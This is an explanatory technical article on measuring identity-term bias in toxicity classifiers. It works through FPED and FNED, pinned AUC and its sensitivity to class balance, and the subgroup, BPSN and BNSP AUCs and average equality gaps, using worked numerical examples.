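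The FPED adds up the gaps for all terms, so comparing totals from lists of different lengths can be misleading. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) lists an FPED of 0.147 for a sexism classifier tested on two genders and 7.413 for a toxicity classifier tested on 50 terms. The second figure is 50 times the first, but dividing each by its number of terms gives average gaps of 0.07 and 0.15, so the average gap is only about twice as large. Seshadri and colleagues mention that a developer might require the FPED and FNED to stay below fixed limits before releasing a model, but such limits are meaningful only for a particular list of terms.

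Dividing by the number of terms solves this problem but makes a large gap for a single term even harder to detect. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 0.30 for "gay" and 0.02 for every other term. With three other terms, the FPED is 0.42 and the average gap is 0.105. With 49 other terms, the FPED is 0.55, but the average gap falls to 0.011, which looks negligible even though the FPR for "gay" is still 0.30.

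Which terms are on the list matters as well as how many, because every term counts equally. The 50 terms in Dixon and colleagues' charts include eight for age ("teenage", "young", "younger", "millennial", "middle aged", "old", "older" and "elderly") but only three for disability ("blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed"). A classifier that mishandles all the words for age can get a much higher FPED than one that mishandles all the words for disability just as badly. Averaging the terms for each group before comparing groups would avoid this.

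Finally, a sum of zero can result from how the test works. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, tried replacing every identity term with the same placeholder. This made all versions of a template identical, so they received the same score, and the FPED and FNED were both 0.00. But on real comments that contained identity terms, the classifier did worse than an ordinary one, with an F1 score of 0.53 instead of 0.69. F1 combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flags that are correct.

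### One threshold out of many

Both sums depend on the threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, as Garg and colleagues note in their survey of toxic-speech detection. Suppose four harmless comments with "gay" score 0.85, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.20, and four with "Canadian" score 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags two comments from each group, and the FPED is 0. At 0.7, it flags two comments with "gay" and none with "Canadian", so the overall FPR is 0.25 and the FPED is 0.50. At 0.9, it flags nothing and the FPED is 0 again. An auditor who tested only 0.5 or 0.9 would find no bias, even though the classifier scores the comments with "gay" higher at every rank.

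The threshold also limits how large the FPED can be. For n equally frequent terms and a given overall FPR, the sum can't exceed

2n × FPR × (1 − FPR),

and it reaches this cap only if the classifier flags every harmless sentence for some terms and none for the rest. With four terms, the cap is 0.72 at an overall FPR of 0.10 and about 0.08 at an overall FPR of 0.01. Raising the threshold lowers the overall FPR, so a high enough threshold will force the FPED down even if the remaining false positives all concern one group.

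A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the same effect after a change in training. They trained a classifier on about 1.4 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform, and tested it on the 2018 templates. Its overall FPR was 0.035 and its FPED was 3.09. They then retrained it, reweighting the comments to stop identity terms from predicting the label. The overall FPR fell to 0.001 and the FPED to 0.085. By the formula above, the caps for 50 terms are 3.4 and 0.10, so the FPED was close to its cap both times, though the second comparison is rough because 0.001 is a rounded figure. The FPED thus seems to have fallen mainly because there were far fewer false positives, and those that remained were still concentrated on a few terms. Retraining did improve the classifier, since the overall FNR also fell slightly, from 0.068 to 0.061, but the drop in the FPED alone might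 wrongly suggest that the classifier had learned to spread its errors evenly.

Dixon and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia comments to set each model's threshold at its equal error rate, the point where its FPR and FNR are the same, and then applied that threshold to the templates. Choosing a separate threshold for each model makes the comparison fairer, because retraining can shift all of a model's scores without changing how well it ranks comments.

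Few sites would want to use this threshold. In the Wikipedia test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the two error rates were both 10%, the classifier would flag 86 toxic comments and 90 harmless ones out of every 1,000, so more than half of the flagged comments would be harmless. A site that deletes flagged comments automatically would probably choose a higher threshold, where the FPED could be quite different. Dixon and colleagues point out that a tester can use several thresholds. An auditor for a particular site could report both sums at each threshold the site might adopt.

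### The 2018 mitigation experiment

Dixon and colleagues used the two sums to test a mitigation method. Their training data had too few harmless comments with identity terms, so they added passages containing those terms from Wikipedia articles, assuming that published articles are not toxic. They checked 1,000 passages by hand and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. For each term that was much too common in toxic comments, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts because their models were sensitive to length.

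In total they added 4,620 passages to the 127,820 training comments. Most of the added passages probably contained the word "gay". About 640 training comments already contained the word, and some 58% of those were toxic. Ignoring the adjustment for length, it would take roughly 3,200 harmless passages containing the word to bring the toxic share down to 9.6%.

The experiment compared three versions of the same convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects short patterns of words. The team trained one on the original comments only, one on the comments plus the 4,620 chosen passages, and a third, the control, on the comments plus 4,620 passages picked at random from Wikipedia articles. The control let the team check whether an improvement came simply from having more harmless text. They trained each version ten times because a network's results vary between training runs.

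| Training data | FPED, as published | Average FPR gap per term (inferred) | FNED, as published | Average FNR gap per term (inferred) | AUC on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 0.148 | 36.73 | 0.073 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 0.155 | 36.91 | 0.074 | 0.946 |
| With chosen passages | 52.94 | 0.106 | 30.73 | 0.061 | 0.960 |

The published sums are too large to come from a single run. A list of 50 terms has 50 gaps, none larger than 1, so FPED can't exceed 50, or 25 if the terms are equally frequent. The published figures are most likely totals over ten runs, which would make the original model's FPED about 7.4 per run, an average gap of 0.15 per term.

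Zhang and colleagues' paper supports this reading. It lists Dixon and colleagues' FPEDs as 7.413 and 5.294, exactly a tenth of the published values, and describes all its results as averages over ten runs. Zhang and colleagues also ran the original code with their own weighting method and got an FPED of 4.798, on the same scale. The 2018 figures are therefore probably not sums of percentage points from a single run, which would make the first FPED 0.74.

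The division by ten remains an inference, because the original team's published code doesn't show how the FPED combines training runs. Their notebook, *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), groups several runs of a model into a "family" and reports one equality difference for the whole family, but it computes a different metric. The relative changes don't depend on this division.

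Adding the chosen passages cut the FPED by 29% and the FNED by 16%, and also reduced the equality difference for pinned AUC. The random passages raised the FPED by 5% and left the FNED almost unchanged, so adding more harmless text was not enough by itself to narrow the gaps. The chosen passages had almost no effect on overall performance, with an AUC on ordinary comments of 0.959, compared with 0.960 for the original model.

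The FNED fell even though the team added only harmless text, which could have taught the model to overlook abuse containing the same words. Dixon and colleagues expected less effect on false negatives and mainly wanted to avoid widening the gaps. One likely reason for the fall is that the original model also gave inflated scores to toxic sentences with words like "gay", and so missed unusually few of them. Lowering those scores would raise the FNR for these terms towards the average. If so, part of the improvement in the FNED came from catching slightly less of the abuse aimed at these groups, which again shows why the direction of a gap matters.

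More than two-thirds of the original FPED remained, and an average gap of 11 points per term is still large. The experiment also can't show whether the method helps with words outside the list, because the same list determined both the added passages and the test. Since the harmless passages came from encyclopedia articles, they contained few examples of people talking about themselves.

The 2018 figures are hard to compare with later ones, even with the scale settled. Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network on the same Wikipedia data and report an FPED of 2.77 and an FNED of 3.51, averaged over five runs. The FPED is well under half the 7.4 inferred for the 2018 model, while the FNED is close to the inferred 3.7. Differences in the templates, terms or thresholds could account for the lower FPED.

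### Other ways to compare the groups

The FPED compares each term with the whole test set, but there are other options. Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 metrics of the relevant kind, 22 of which fit a common scheme. Each metric has a scoring function φ, which gives a number (or a set of numbers) for a group's sentences, such as their FPR. It also has a comparison function d, which turns the scores of different groups into a measure of how far apart they are. The scheme has three forms:

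- Background comparison: (1/N) · Σₜ d(φ, φ(t))
- Pairwise comparison: (1/N) · Σ d(φ(t), φ(u)), summed over all pairs of groups t and u
- Multi-group comparison: d(φ(t₁), φ(t₂), …, φ(tₙ)), with all groups compared at once

N is a normalising factor, usually the number of groups or of pairs. The FPED is a background comparison in which φ is the FPR, d is the absolute difference, the background is the whole test set and N is 1, so there is no normalisation. Applied to the two invented classifiers from the start of this section, the main variants give these results:

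| Comparison of false-positive rates | Classifier A (0.30, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02) | Classifier B (0.20, 0.20, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Each term with the whole set, summed (FPED) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Each term with the whole set, averaged | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Each term with all other terms, averaged | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Every pair of terms, averaged | 0.147 | 0.133 |
| Largest rate minus smallest rate | 0.28 | 0.20 |

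Comparing a term with only the other terms keeps it from affecting its own benchmark. When all terms are equally frequent, this only multiplies every gap by n/(n − 1), or 4/3 here. It matters much more when one term dominates the data. Suppose "gay" appeared in 70% of the harmless sentences and each of the other terms in 10%. Classifier A's overall FPR would rise to 0.22. The gaps for "deaf" and "Canadian" would be 0.20, but the gap for "gay" would be only 0.08. That would be the smallest of the four, even though "gay" has the highest FPR, because sentences containing "gay" would largely determine the overall rate. Compared with the other three terms, "gay" would have a gap of 0.27.

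A tester can also use one group as the background for all the others, such as comparing "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" with "straight". Czarnowska and colleagues suggest this for studies that ask whether a classifier treats disadvantaged groups differently from a privileged one. The choice of background group needs care because the classifier may handle that group unusually well or badly.

The difference between the largest and smallest rates separates classifiers A and B most clearly, and it doesn't grow just because a list contains more terms with similar rates. PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, has a function that computes it for any measure of performance. A fairness library from Oracle can return the largest distance, the average, or every distance separately.

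This variant uses only the highest and lowest rates. In an example from the tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model selects 22.6% of male applicants, 14.9% of female applicants and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The largest difference is 12 percentage points, and it would be the same if the model selected 11% or 22% of the women. A maximum is also sensitive to chance, because a term with few sentences can easily have an extreme rate. Sampling error affects the sums and averages too, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that the resulting overestimates can lead to costly and unnecessary retraining.

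Czarnowska and colleagues compared the metrics on two sentiment classifiers and a model that picks out names of people, places and organisations. They used template sentences about gender, sexual orientation, religion, race, age, disability and nationality. They did not test toxicity classifiers, where the effects may be larger or smaller, but most of their conclusions follow from how the metrics work.

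"Quantifying Social Biases in NLP: A Generalization and Empirical Comparison of Extrinsic Fairness Metrics" (Czarnowska et al., 2021) criticises FPED and FNED because they are not normalised, so results from different lists of groups can't be compared and bias can look larger than it is. Dividing by the number of groups gave much lower values. The paper considers this especially important because many later papers rely on these two metrics alone. It also found that averaging can make bias look smaller. A named-entity recognition model performed differently on the richest countries than on the others, but averaging over all the country groups diluted the difference. The paper recommends reporting the result for each group whenever possible.

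A ratio of error rates does not show the size of the difference between them. False-positive rates of 0.2% and 0.1% have the same ratio as rates of 40% and 20%, but the first difference affects one in every 1,000 harmless comments and the second affects 200. When Czarnowska and colleagues compared sentences with female and male names, a small difference between two low error rates produced a large ratio. They advise against using ratios unless the original rates are also reported.

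Only two of the 15 metrics tested keep the sign of the difference. Those two showed that the name-finding model was less confident that the names of the richest countries were places, a direction few people would have guessed from the absolute gaps.

Czarnowska and colleagues found that metrics based on a classifier's thresholded decisions missed some differences that were visible in its scores, so they recommend using at least one metric of each kind.

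## Pinned AUC and how unequal class balance distorts it

FPED and FNED depend on a threshold, so they are of little use to a site that only sorts comments by score. Dixon and colleagues therefore also wanted to measure bias in the scores themselves. AUC was the obvious candidate, but in its usual form it can miss identity-term bias.

### Why ordinary AUC misses a shifted group

Dixon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated classifier and three groups of comments, one for each of the words "tall", "average" and "short". The classifier gives much higher scores to comments containing "short", whether they are toxic or harmless.

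| Measure | "tall" | "average" | "short" | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Pinned AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | – |

The AUC within each group is 0.93, because raising all of a group's scores together leaves their order unchanged. On the combined comments it drops to 0.79, because many harmless comments with "short" outscore toxic comments from the other two groups. The drop shows that there is a problem but not which group has it, and a classifier that was mediocre on all comments could also have a combined AUC of 0.79.

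The overall AUC of 0.79 also understates the problem, because it includes pairs from within a single group. If the three groups are the same size and have the same share of toxic comments, a third of all pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment come from within one group, where the AUC is 0.93. The pairs that cross groups must then have an average AUC of only 0.72.

The same thing happens with real scores. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The model's AUC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, which looks slightly favourable to Black defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who had not reoffended as safer than white defendants who had committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs. With the races reversed, it ranked 81% of pairs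 correctly. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, had cited similar within-group AUCs as evidence that its scores were fair.

### Pinning a group to the whole test set

Pinned AUC mixes one group's comments with comments in general, so that a shift in the group's scores disturbs the ranking. To compute it for a term t, the tester takes a sample of comments containing t and an equally large sample from the whole test set, puts them together and calculates the AUC of the result. If D is the whole set, Dₜ the comments containing t, and s a sampling function, then

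pAUC(t) = AUC(s(Dₜ) + s(D)), where |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|.

In the simulated example, the pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for both "tall" and "average". The latter two values are also well below 0.93 because the general half of each pinned set contains "short" comments, whose scores are inflated. A group's pinned AUC therefore has to be compared with those of other groups.

The tester can include or exclude the group's own comments in the general half of the sample, and can represent all groups equally or in their natural proportions. Dixon and colleagues left a full comparison of these variants to future work. The choice between equal and natural proportions makes no difference on their template set, because every term appears equally often.

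To summarise all the terms in one number, they defined the pinned AUC equality difference in the same way as the FPED:

Σₜ |AUC − pAUC(t)|,

where AUC is the value for the whole template set. It was 6.37 for the original model in their 2018 mitigation experiment, 4.07 after they added the chosen harmless passages, and 6.84 for the control with random passages. The chosen passages thus cut it by 36%, somewhat more than the 29% fall in the FPED.

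Like the published FPEDs, these figures are probably totals over ten training runs. An equality difference of 6.37 from a single run would mean an average gap of 0.127 across 50 terms. The overall AUC was 0.952, so no term's AUC could exceed it by more than 0.048, and nearly all of them would have had to be far below it. Dividing by ten gives a more plausible average gap of 0.013.

The sum can assign the gaps to the wrong groups. In the simulated example, "short" is the group with the inflated scores, but it contributes nothing because its comments have pulled the combined AUC down to 0.79, the level of its own pinned AUC. "Tall" and "average" contribute 0.05 each. With 50 terms and a few outliers, the combined AUC stays close to the typical term's pinned AUC, and the outliers contribute the largest gaps. With three or four groups, a tester should look at the individual pinned AUCs.

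Dixon and colleagues also published a version that squares each gap before adding them up. In their demonstration notebook, which uses three training runs per model, the results are 0.036 for the original model, 0.016 for the mitigated one and 0.076 for the control. The order is the same as before, but the control looks about twice as biased as the original instead of 7% more. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, which may explain part of the change, and the smaller number of runs may explain some of the rest. Figures from the two versions are not comparable.

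Pinned AUC was soon used outside the original experiment. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that developers publish a short standard document with each model, stating its intended uses and its performance for different groups. Its example for Perspective's toxicity classifier measures performance by pinned AUC on template sentences. Version 1 of the classifier did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 was more even across terms.

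### Four AUCs in one number

In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the Jigsaw team found that its own metric could hide bias when groups differ in their share of toxic comments.

An AUC is the share of pairs that are ordered correctly. We can therefore calculate it by sorting the pairs by the groups their comments come from, computing an AUC for each kind of pair, and averaging these AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) give a six-item example in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. Adapted to comments, the first group has two toxic comments that score 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one that scores 0.4. The second has a toxic comment that scores 0.6 and two harmless ones that score 0.7 and 0.3.

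| Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | Pairs | Correctly ordered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | First group | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| First group | Second group | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Second group | First group | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Second group | Second group | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either | Either | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

The overall AUC is (2 × 1.0 + 4 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 0.89. That looks good, even though the classifier does no better than chance within the second group.

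A pinned set has two halves, the subgroup and the general sample, which serves as the background. It therefore contains four kinds of pair. Two of the AUCs compare toxic and harmless comments from the same half. The other two cross the halves: BPSN AUC compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments, and BNSP AUC compares toxic subgroup comments with harmless background comments. ("Positive" here means toxic.) If p is the toxic share of the subgroup half and q that of the background half, then

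pAUC = [q(1 − q) · background AUC + p(1 − p) · subgroup AUC + q(1 − p) · BPSN AUC + p(1 − q) · BNSP AUC] / [(p + q)(2 − p − q)].

When p equals q, each of the four weights is one quarter, even if the classes differ in size. For example, the weights are equal when the subgroup and the full test set are both 8% toxic.

Class balance can affect the pinned AUC, even though AUC is known for not depending on it. Doubling the number of harmless comments from every group would leave the pinned AUC unchanged. But if only the subgroup loses harmless comments, a random harmless comment is less likely to come from the subgroup and a random toxic comment is more likely to. The pinned AUC then averages over a different mixture of pairs. Kallus and Zhou, who derived the same decomposition for risk scores, write each weight as the share of one class that comes from one group times the share of the other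 class that comes from the other group.

Even with equal weights, averaging dilutes a severe bias. Suppose a classifier scored every harmless comment about a group above every toxic comment about anyone else, and ordered all other pairs correctly. The BPSN AUC would be 0, but the pinned AUC would still be 0.75.

### Deleting sentences without changing the model

The Jigsaw team tested how class balance affects the pinned AUC for "gay" on the template set, which contains 1,514 sentences with the word, half of them toxic. They removed half of the harmless ones at random, which left 1,136 sentences, two-thirds of them toxic, and recomputed the pinned AUC. They repeated this 100 times so that the result wouldn't depend on which sentences they removed.

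Borkan and colleagues report three of the four component AUCs for version 1 of Perspective's toxicity model on the full template set. Assuming about 0.97 for the fourth, the background AUC, one can reconstruct what happened:

| Toxic and harmless comments compared | AUC | Weight, full set | Weight after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the background | 0.97 (assumed) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Both with "gay" | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
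| Toxic background, harmless "gay" (BPSN) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Toxic "gay", harmless background (BNSP) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Pinned AUC, calculated | | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Pinned AUC, published | | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The weights follow from the sentence counts. After the removal, the subgroup half has 757 toxic and about 379 harmless sentences, and the background half shrinks to the same size, with about 568 of each. Together they have 1,325 toxic and 947 harmless sentences, which form about 1.25 million pairs of one toxic and one harmless sentence. Only 568 × 379 of these, or 17%, compare a toxic background sentence with a harmless sentence containing "gay". The small mismatch in the first column of results probably comes from the assumed background AUC, since a value of 0.95 would fit both published figures.

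The only bad component is the BPSN AUC of 0.57, which means that a harmless sentence with "gay" outscored a toxic sentence about someone else almost half the time. The removal left this AUC unchanged but reduced its weight in the pinned AUC, so the measured bias fell.

The rise from 0.87 to 0.91 is large compared with the improvements that the metric is supposed to detect. On the full set, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.96 by version 6, which Jigsaw had trained with its mitigation method. Deleting some test sentences therefore raised the score almost half as much as years of work on the model did. On the reduced set, version 6 scored 0.97, so the improvement between versions shrank from 0.09 to 0.06.

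The effect grows with the imbalance. By the formula above, removing nine-tenths of the harmless sentences with "gay" would raise version 1's pinned AUC to about 0.97, the same as version 6's on the reduced set. Removing half of the toxic sentences instead would lower version 1's pinned AUC to about 0.84.

Class balance can reverse the ranking of two classifiers by pinned AUC. Suppose two classifiers both have a background AUC of 0.97 and a subgroup AUC of 0.98. The first scores harmless comments about the group too high (BPSN 0.70, BNSP 1.00), while the second makes milder errors of both kinds (BPSN 0.90, BNSP 0.86). On the full template set, the second has the higher pinned AUC, 0.93 against 0.91. Removing half of the group's harmless sentences reverses the order, to 0.94 for the first and 0.92 for the second. A developer using pinned AUC to choose between two mitigation methods would then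 pick a different one only because the test set had changed.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, prove that such reversals are a general risk with AUCs computed over several groups. They change the proportions of the groups rather than the class balance inside one group, but both changes reweight the pairs. In one construction, a score orders toxic and harmless items perfectly within each of three groups but places every item in one group above every item in the next. A second score has an AUC of 0.71 in every group and every mixture. The first score has the higher AUC in every group and in every mixture of two groups, but on an equal mixture of all three its AUC is only 0.67, below the second score's.

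How often this happens in practice is less clear. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are, using four sets of questions. In 239 comparisons, one method beat another on every set, but in 66 of these the second method scored higher on some mixture of the sets. Many of the reversals they examined depended on how answers were judged correct. All 66 disappeared when they rescaled each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every set. By contrast, in a test with an image classifier and four families of image damage, one score beat another in every family in 15 comparisons, and none of these reversed under any mixture.

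### Balanced templates and real comments

Class balance doesn't distort pinned AUC on the original template set, because every term fills the same patterns. Each term therefore has the same toxic share as the whole set, and all four weights are one quarter. If "gay" has a lower pinned AUC than "Canadian", the difference must come from the scores, apart from some chance variation in the general sample. This holds for the values published in 2018, and for those in the Perspective model card if its templates kept the balance. It may not hold for a template set in which some patterns exist only for some groups.

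Real comments are not balanced this way, so the Jigsaw team advised against using pinned AUC on them. In the Civil Comments data, according to the team's notebook *FATES Bias Analysis*, 28% of comments about gay people are toxic, compared with 9% of those about Christians and 8% of all comments. By the formula, the BPSN AUC would have a weight of 0.23 in the pinned AUC for Christians and 0.10 in that for gay people. If a classifier treated both groups as badly as version 1 treated "gay", with the four AUCs in the table above, its pinned AUC would be 0.89 for Christians and 0.95 for gay people. The metric would be least sensitive to false positives for the groups that attract the most abuse, which are also the groups whose names a classifier is most likely to learn to treat as a sign of toxicity.

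A tester could restore the balance by discarding comments, but for gay people in Civil Comments that would mean discarding more than three-quarters of the toxic ones. A simpler method is to keep all the comments, compute the component AUCs separately and average them with fixed weights. The notebook uses a similar method to sort the terms in the template set. It takes the plain average of the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs and leaves out the background AUC, which carries little information about the group. For "gay" in version 1 the result is 0.85, and it would stay about the same however many harmless sentences the tester removed.

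Even with fixed weights, an average doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. A BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00 give the same average as the reverse, but in the first case harmless mentions of the group score too high, and in the second case attacks on the group score too low. Borkan and colleagues raise this objection to any single number and report the components separately.

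## Subgroup AUC, cross-group AUC and average equality gaps

Borkan and colleagues proposed reporting five measures for each group instead of a single number. They split a test set into four parts: toxic and harmless comments that mention the group (the subgroup), and toxic and harmless comments that don't (the background). Each measure compares two of these parts.

### Five comparisons between four sets of comments

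Suppose a classifier gives these scores to 12 invented comments:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Subgroup | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 |

Any two parts form nine pairs of comments, which give the following results:

| Measure | Comments compared | Result | Meaning of a bad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless subgroup | 9/9 = 1.00 | Low: the classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
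| BPSN AUC | Toxic background, harmless subgroup | 8/9 = 0.89 | Low: false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | Toxic subgroup, harmless background | 9/9 = 1.00 | Low: false negatives for the group |
| Negative average equality gap (AEG) | Harmless subgroup, harmless background | 1/2 − 1/9 = 0.39 | Above 0: more false positives for the group than for others; below 0: fewer |
| Positive AEG | Toxic subgroup, toxic background | 1/2 − 3/9 = 0.17 | Above 0: fewer false negatives for the group than for others; below 0: more |

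Only one of the pairs behind the three AUCs is in the wrong order, because the harmless subgroup comment scores 0.60 and the toxic background comment scores 0.50. A low BPSN AUC indicates a risk of false positives, since a threshold low enough to catch most toxic comments about other subjects will also catch many harmless comments about the group. When the BNSP AUC is low, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging most harmless comments about other subjects will miss many toxic comments about the group.

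A shift in a group's scores doesn't affect its subgroup AUC, so a low subgroup AUC means that even a threshold chosen for that group alone would work badly. Some current language models have this problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested several as hate-speech detectors and found AUCs from 0.77, for Qwen3-32B on posts about LGBTQ+ people, down to 0.48, which is no better than guessing, for the small model gemma-3-1b-it on posts about Black people.

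The average equality gaps compare comments of the same true class, so here the ideal is that neither side tends to score higher. For both classes the definition is

AEG = 1/2 − P(background comment scores higher than subgroup comment).

An AEG of 0.5 means that every subgroup comment scores higher than every background comment of the same class, and −0.5 means the reverse. If there are no ties, adding 0.5 to the AEG gives the share of pairs in which the subgroup comment scores higher. "Positive" and "negative" in the names refer to the toxic and harmless classes, so the negative AEG can be a positive number, as in the example.

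The AEG depends only on the order of the scores, so an AEG of 0 doesn't guarantee that the two sets have identical means, although Borkan and colleagues write that it does. Suppose all harmless background comments score 0.20, while half the harmless subgroup comments score 0.10 and the other half 0.90. The negative AEG is 0, but the means are 0.20 and 0.50, and at most thresholds the classifier would flag half of the harmless comments about the group and none of the others. The BPSN AUC would probably reveal this, since few toxic comments score above 0.90.

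Unlike pinned AUC, the five measures do not change systematically when a group has more or fewer toxic comments, because each measure compares two sets of comments, each drawn from a single group and class.

The background for a group is everything else in the test set, including comments about other groups. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019), which has code for the three AUCs, also includes comments that nobody has labelled for identity, so the background can contain some comments about the group. The tutorial's chart labels BPSN AUC "negative cross AUC" and BNSP AUC "positive cross AUC".

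### The sign of the average equality gap

Borkan and colleagues give three definitions of the positive AEG and state that they are equivalent, but one has the opposite sign. It starts from a curve. For every threshold, let x be the share of toxic subgroup comments above it and y the share of toxic background comments above it. The AEG is then the area between the curve and the diagonal, which they write as

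∫₀¹ (y − x) dx.

The integral of x from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The integral of y is the area under the curve, which equals the probability P that a background comment scores higher than a subgroup comment, for the same reason that an ordinary AUC is a probability. The expression therefore equals P − 1/2, the negative of the probability form.

In an extreme case, the integral and probability forms of the average equality gap (AEG) have opposite signs. If every toxic subgroup comment scores 0.9 and every toxic background comment scores 0.5, then as the threshold falls, the subgroup's true-positive rate x rises from 0 to 1 before the background's rate y starts to rise. The area under the curve is 0, so the integral is −0.5, whereas the probability form gives +0.5. The published tables match the probability form, since groups with inflated scores have AEGs above zero. But a sentence in the same paper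 links −0.5 to a consistently higher true-positive rate for the subgroup, which matches the integral.

The average equality gap (AEG) uses the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which counts the pairs in which a member of one sample outscores a member of the other. The sign of the AEG depends on whether the software counts the pairs in which the subgroup scores higher or those in which the other sample does. A tester can check the sign by adding 0.1 to all the subgroup's scores, which should never lower the AEG.

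### What simulated score shifts do to each measure

To show what the measures can detect, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven classifiers, each with a different fault in how it scores one subgroup:

| Simulated subgroup scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B: much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
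| C: as B, with mostly toxic comments | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D: much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| E: toxic and harmless too close together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| F: more spread out, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| G: more spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The small shift in case A shows up only in the AEGs. It barely changes the AUCs, because nearly every harmless subgroup comment still scores below the toxic background comments. The larger shift in case B puts the harmless subgroup comment above the toxic background comment in many pairs, and the BPSN AUC falls to 0.76. Case D reverses the direction of the shift in B, so the BNSP AUC is low and the AEGs are negative. Case C repeats B with far more toxic than harmless comments in the subgroup, and every figure stays the same.

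In case E, the classifier scores the group's harmless comments too high and its toxic comments too low. The two AEGs have opposite signs, and the subgroup AUC drops. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs hardly change, so a tester who looked only at those two would conclude that the classifier handles the group well.

None of the five measures detects the difference in case F. The subgroup's scores have the same centres as the background's but vary more, so neither group tends to score higher, and the toxic and harmless scores still don't overlap. In case G they overlap, which lowers the subgroup AUC to 0.92, but the AEGs stay close to zero. Borkan and colleagues say that whether a wider spread is a problem depends on how a site uses the scores, and that a tester who cares about it needs more sensitive measures.

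### Perfect AUCs and unequal error rates

An AUC of 1.0 guarantees that a perfect threshold exists, but not that a site uses it. A formula from Kallus and Zhou helps to show how much this matters. If toxic and harmless scores follow bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, then

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose harmless background comments average 0.2 and toxic ones 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 then misclassifies about one background comment in 750. Now let the classifier add a fixed amount to every harmless comment about one group:

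| Amount added | Negative AEG | BPSN AUC | Group's FPR at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 98% |

After a shift of 0.2, the BPSN AUC still rounds to 1.00, but the classifier flags one in six harmless comments about the group and almost no other harmless comments. A threshold of 0.6 would reduce that share to 2% and miss only 2% of toxic background comments. The AUC is high because such a threshold exists, but a site that set its threshold on comments in general would have no reason to pick it.

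The table also shows why the suite needs both kinds of measure. The AEG responds strongly to small shifts but has almost reached its maximum at a shift of 0.3, so larger shifts barely change it. The BPSN AUC starts to fall at about that point.

A wider spread of scores in one group can also produce unequal error rates. Suppose harmless comments have an average score of 0.2 in both the subgroup and the background, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the subgroup and 0.03 in the background. The negative AEG is 0, but at a threshold of 0.3 the classifier flags 16% of the subgroup's harmless comments and fewer than 0.1% of the background's. Borkan and colleagues prove that an AEG of 0 guarantees equal rates for at least one threshold between the extremes, but that threshold may be impractical. In this example it is 0.2, at which the classifier flags half of the harmless comments in both groups.

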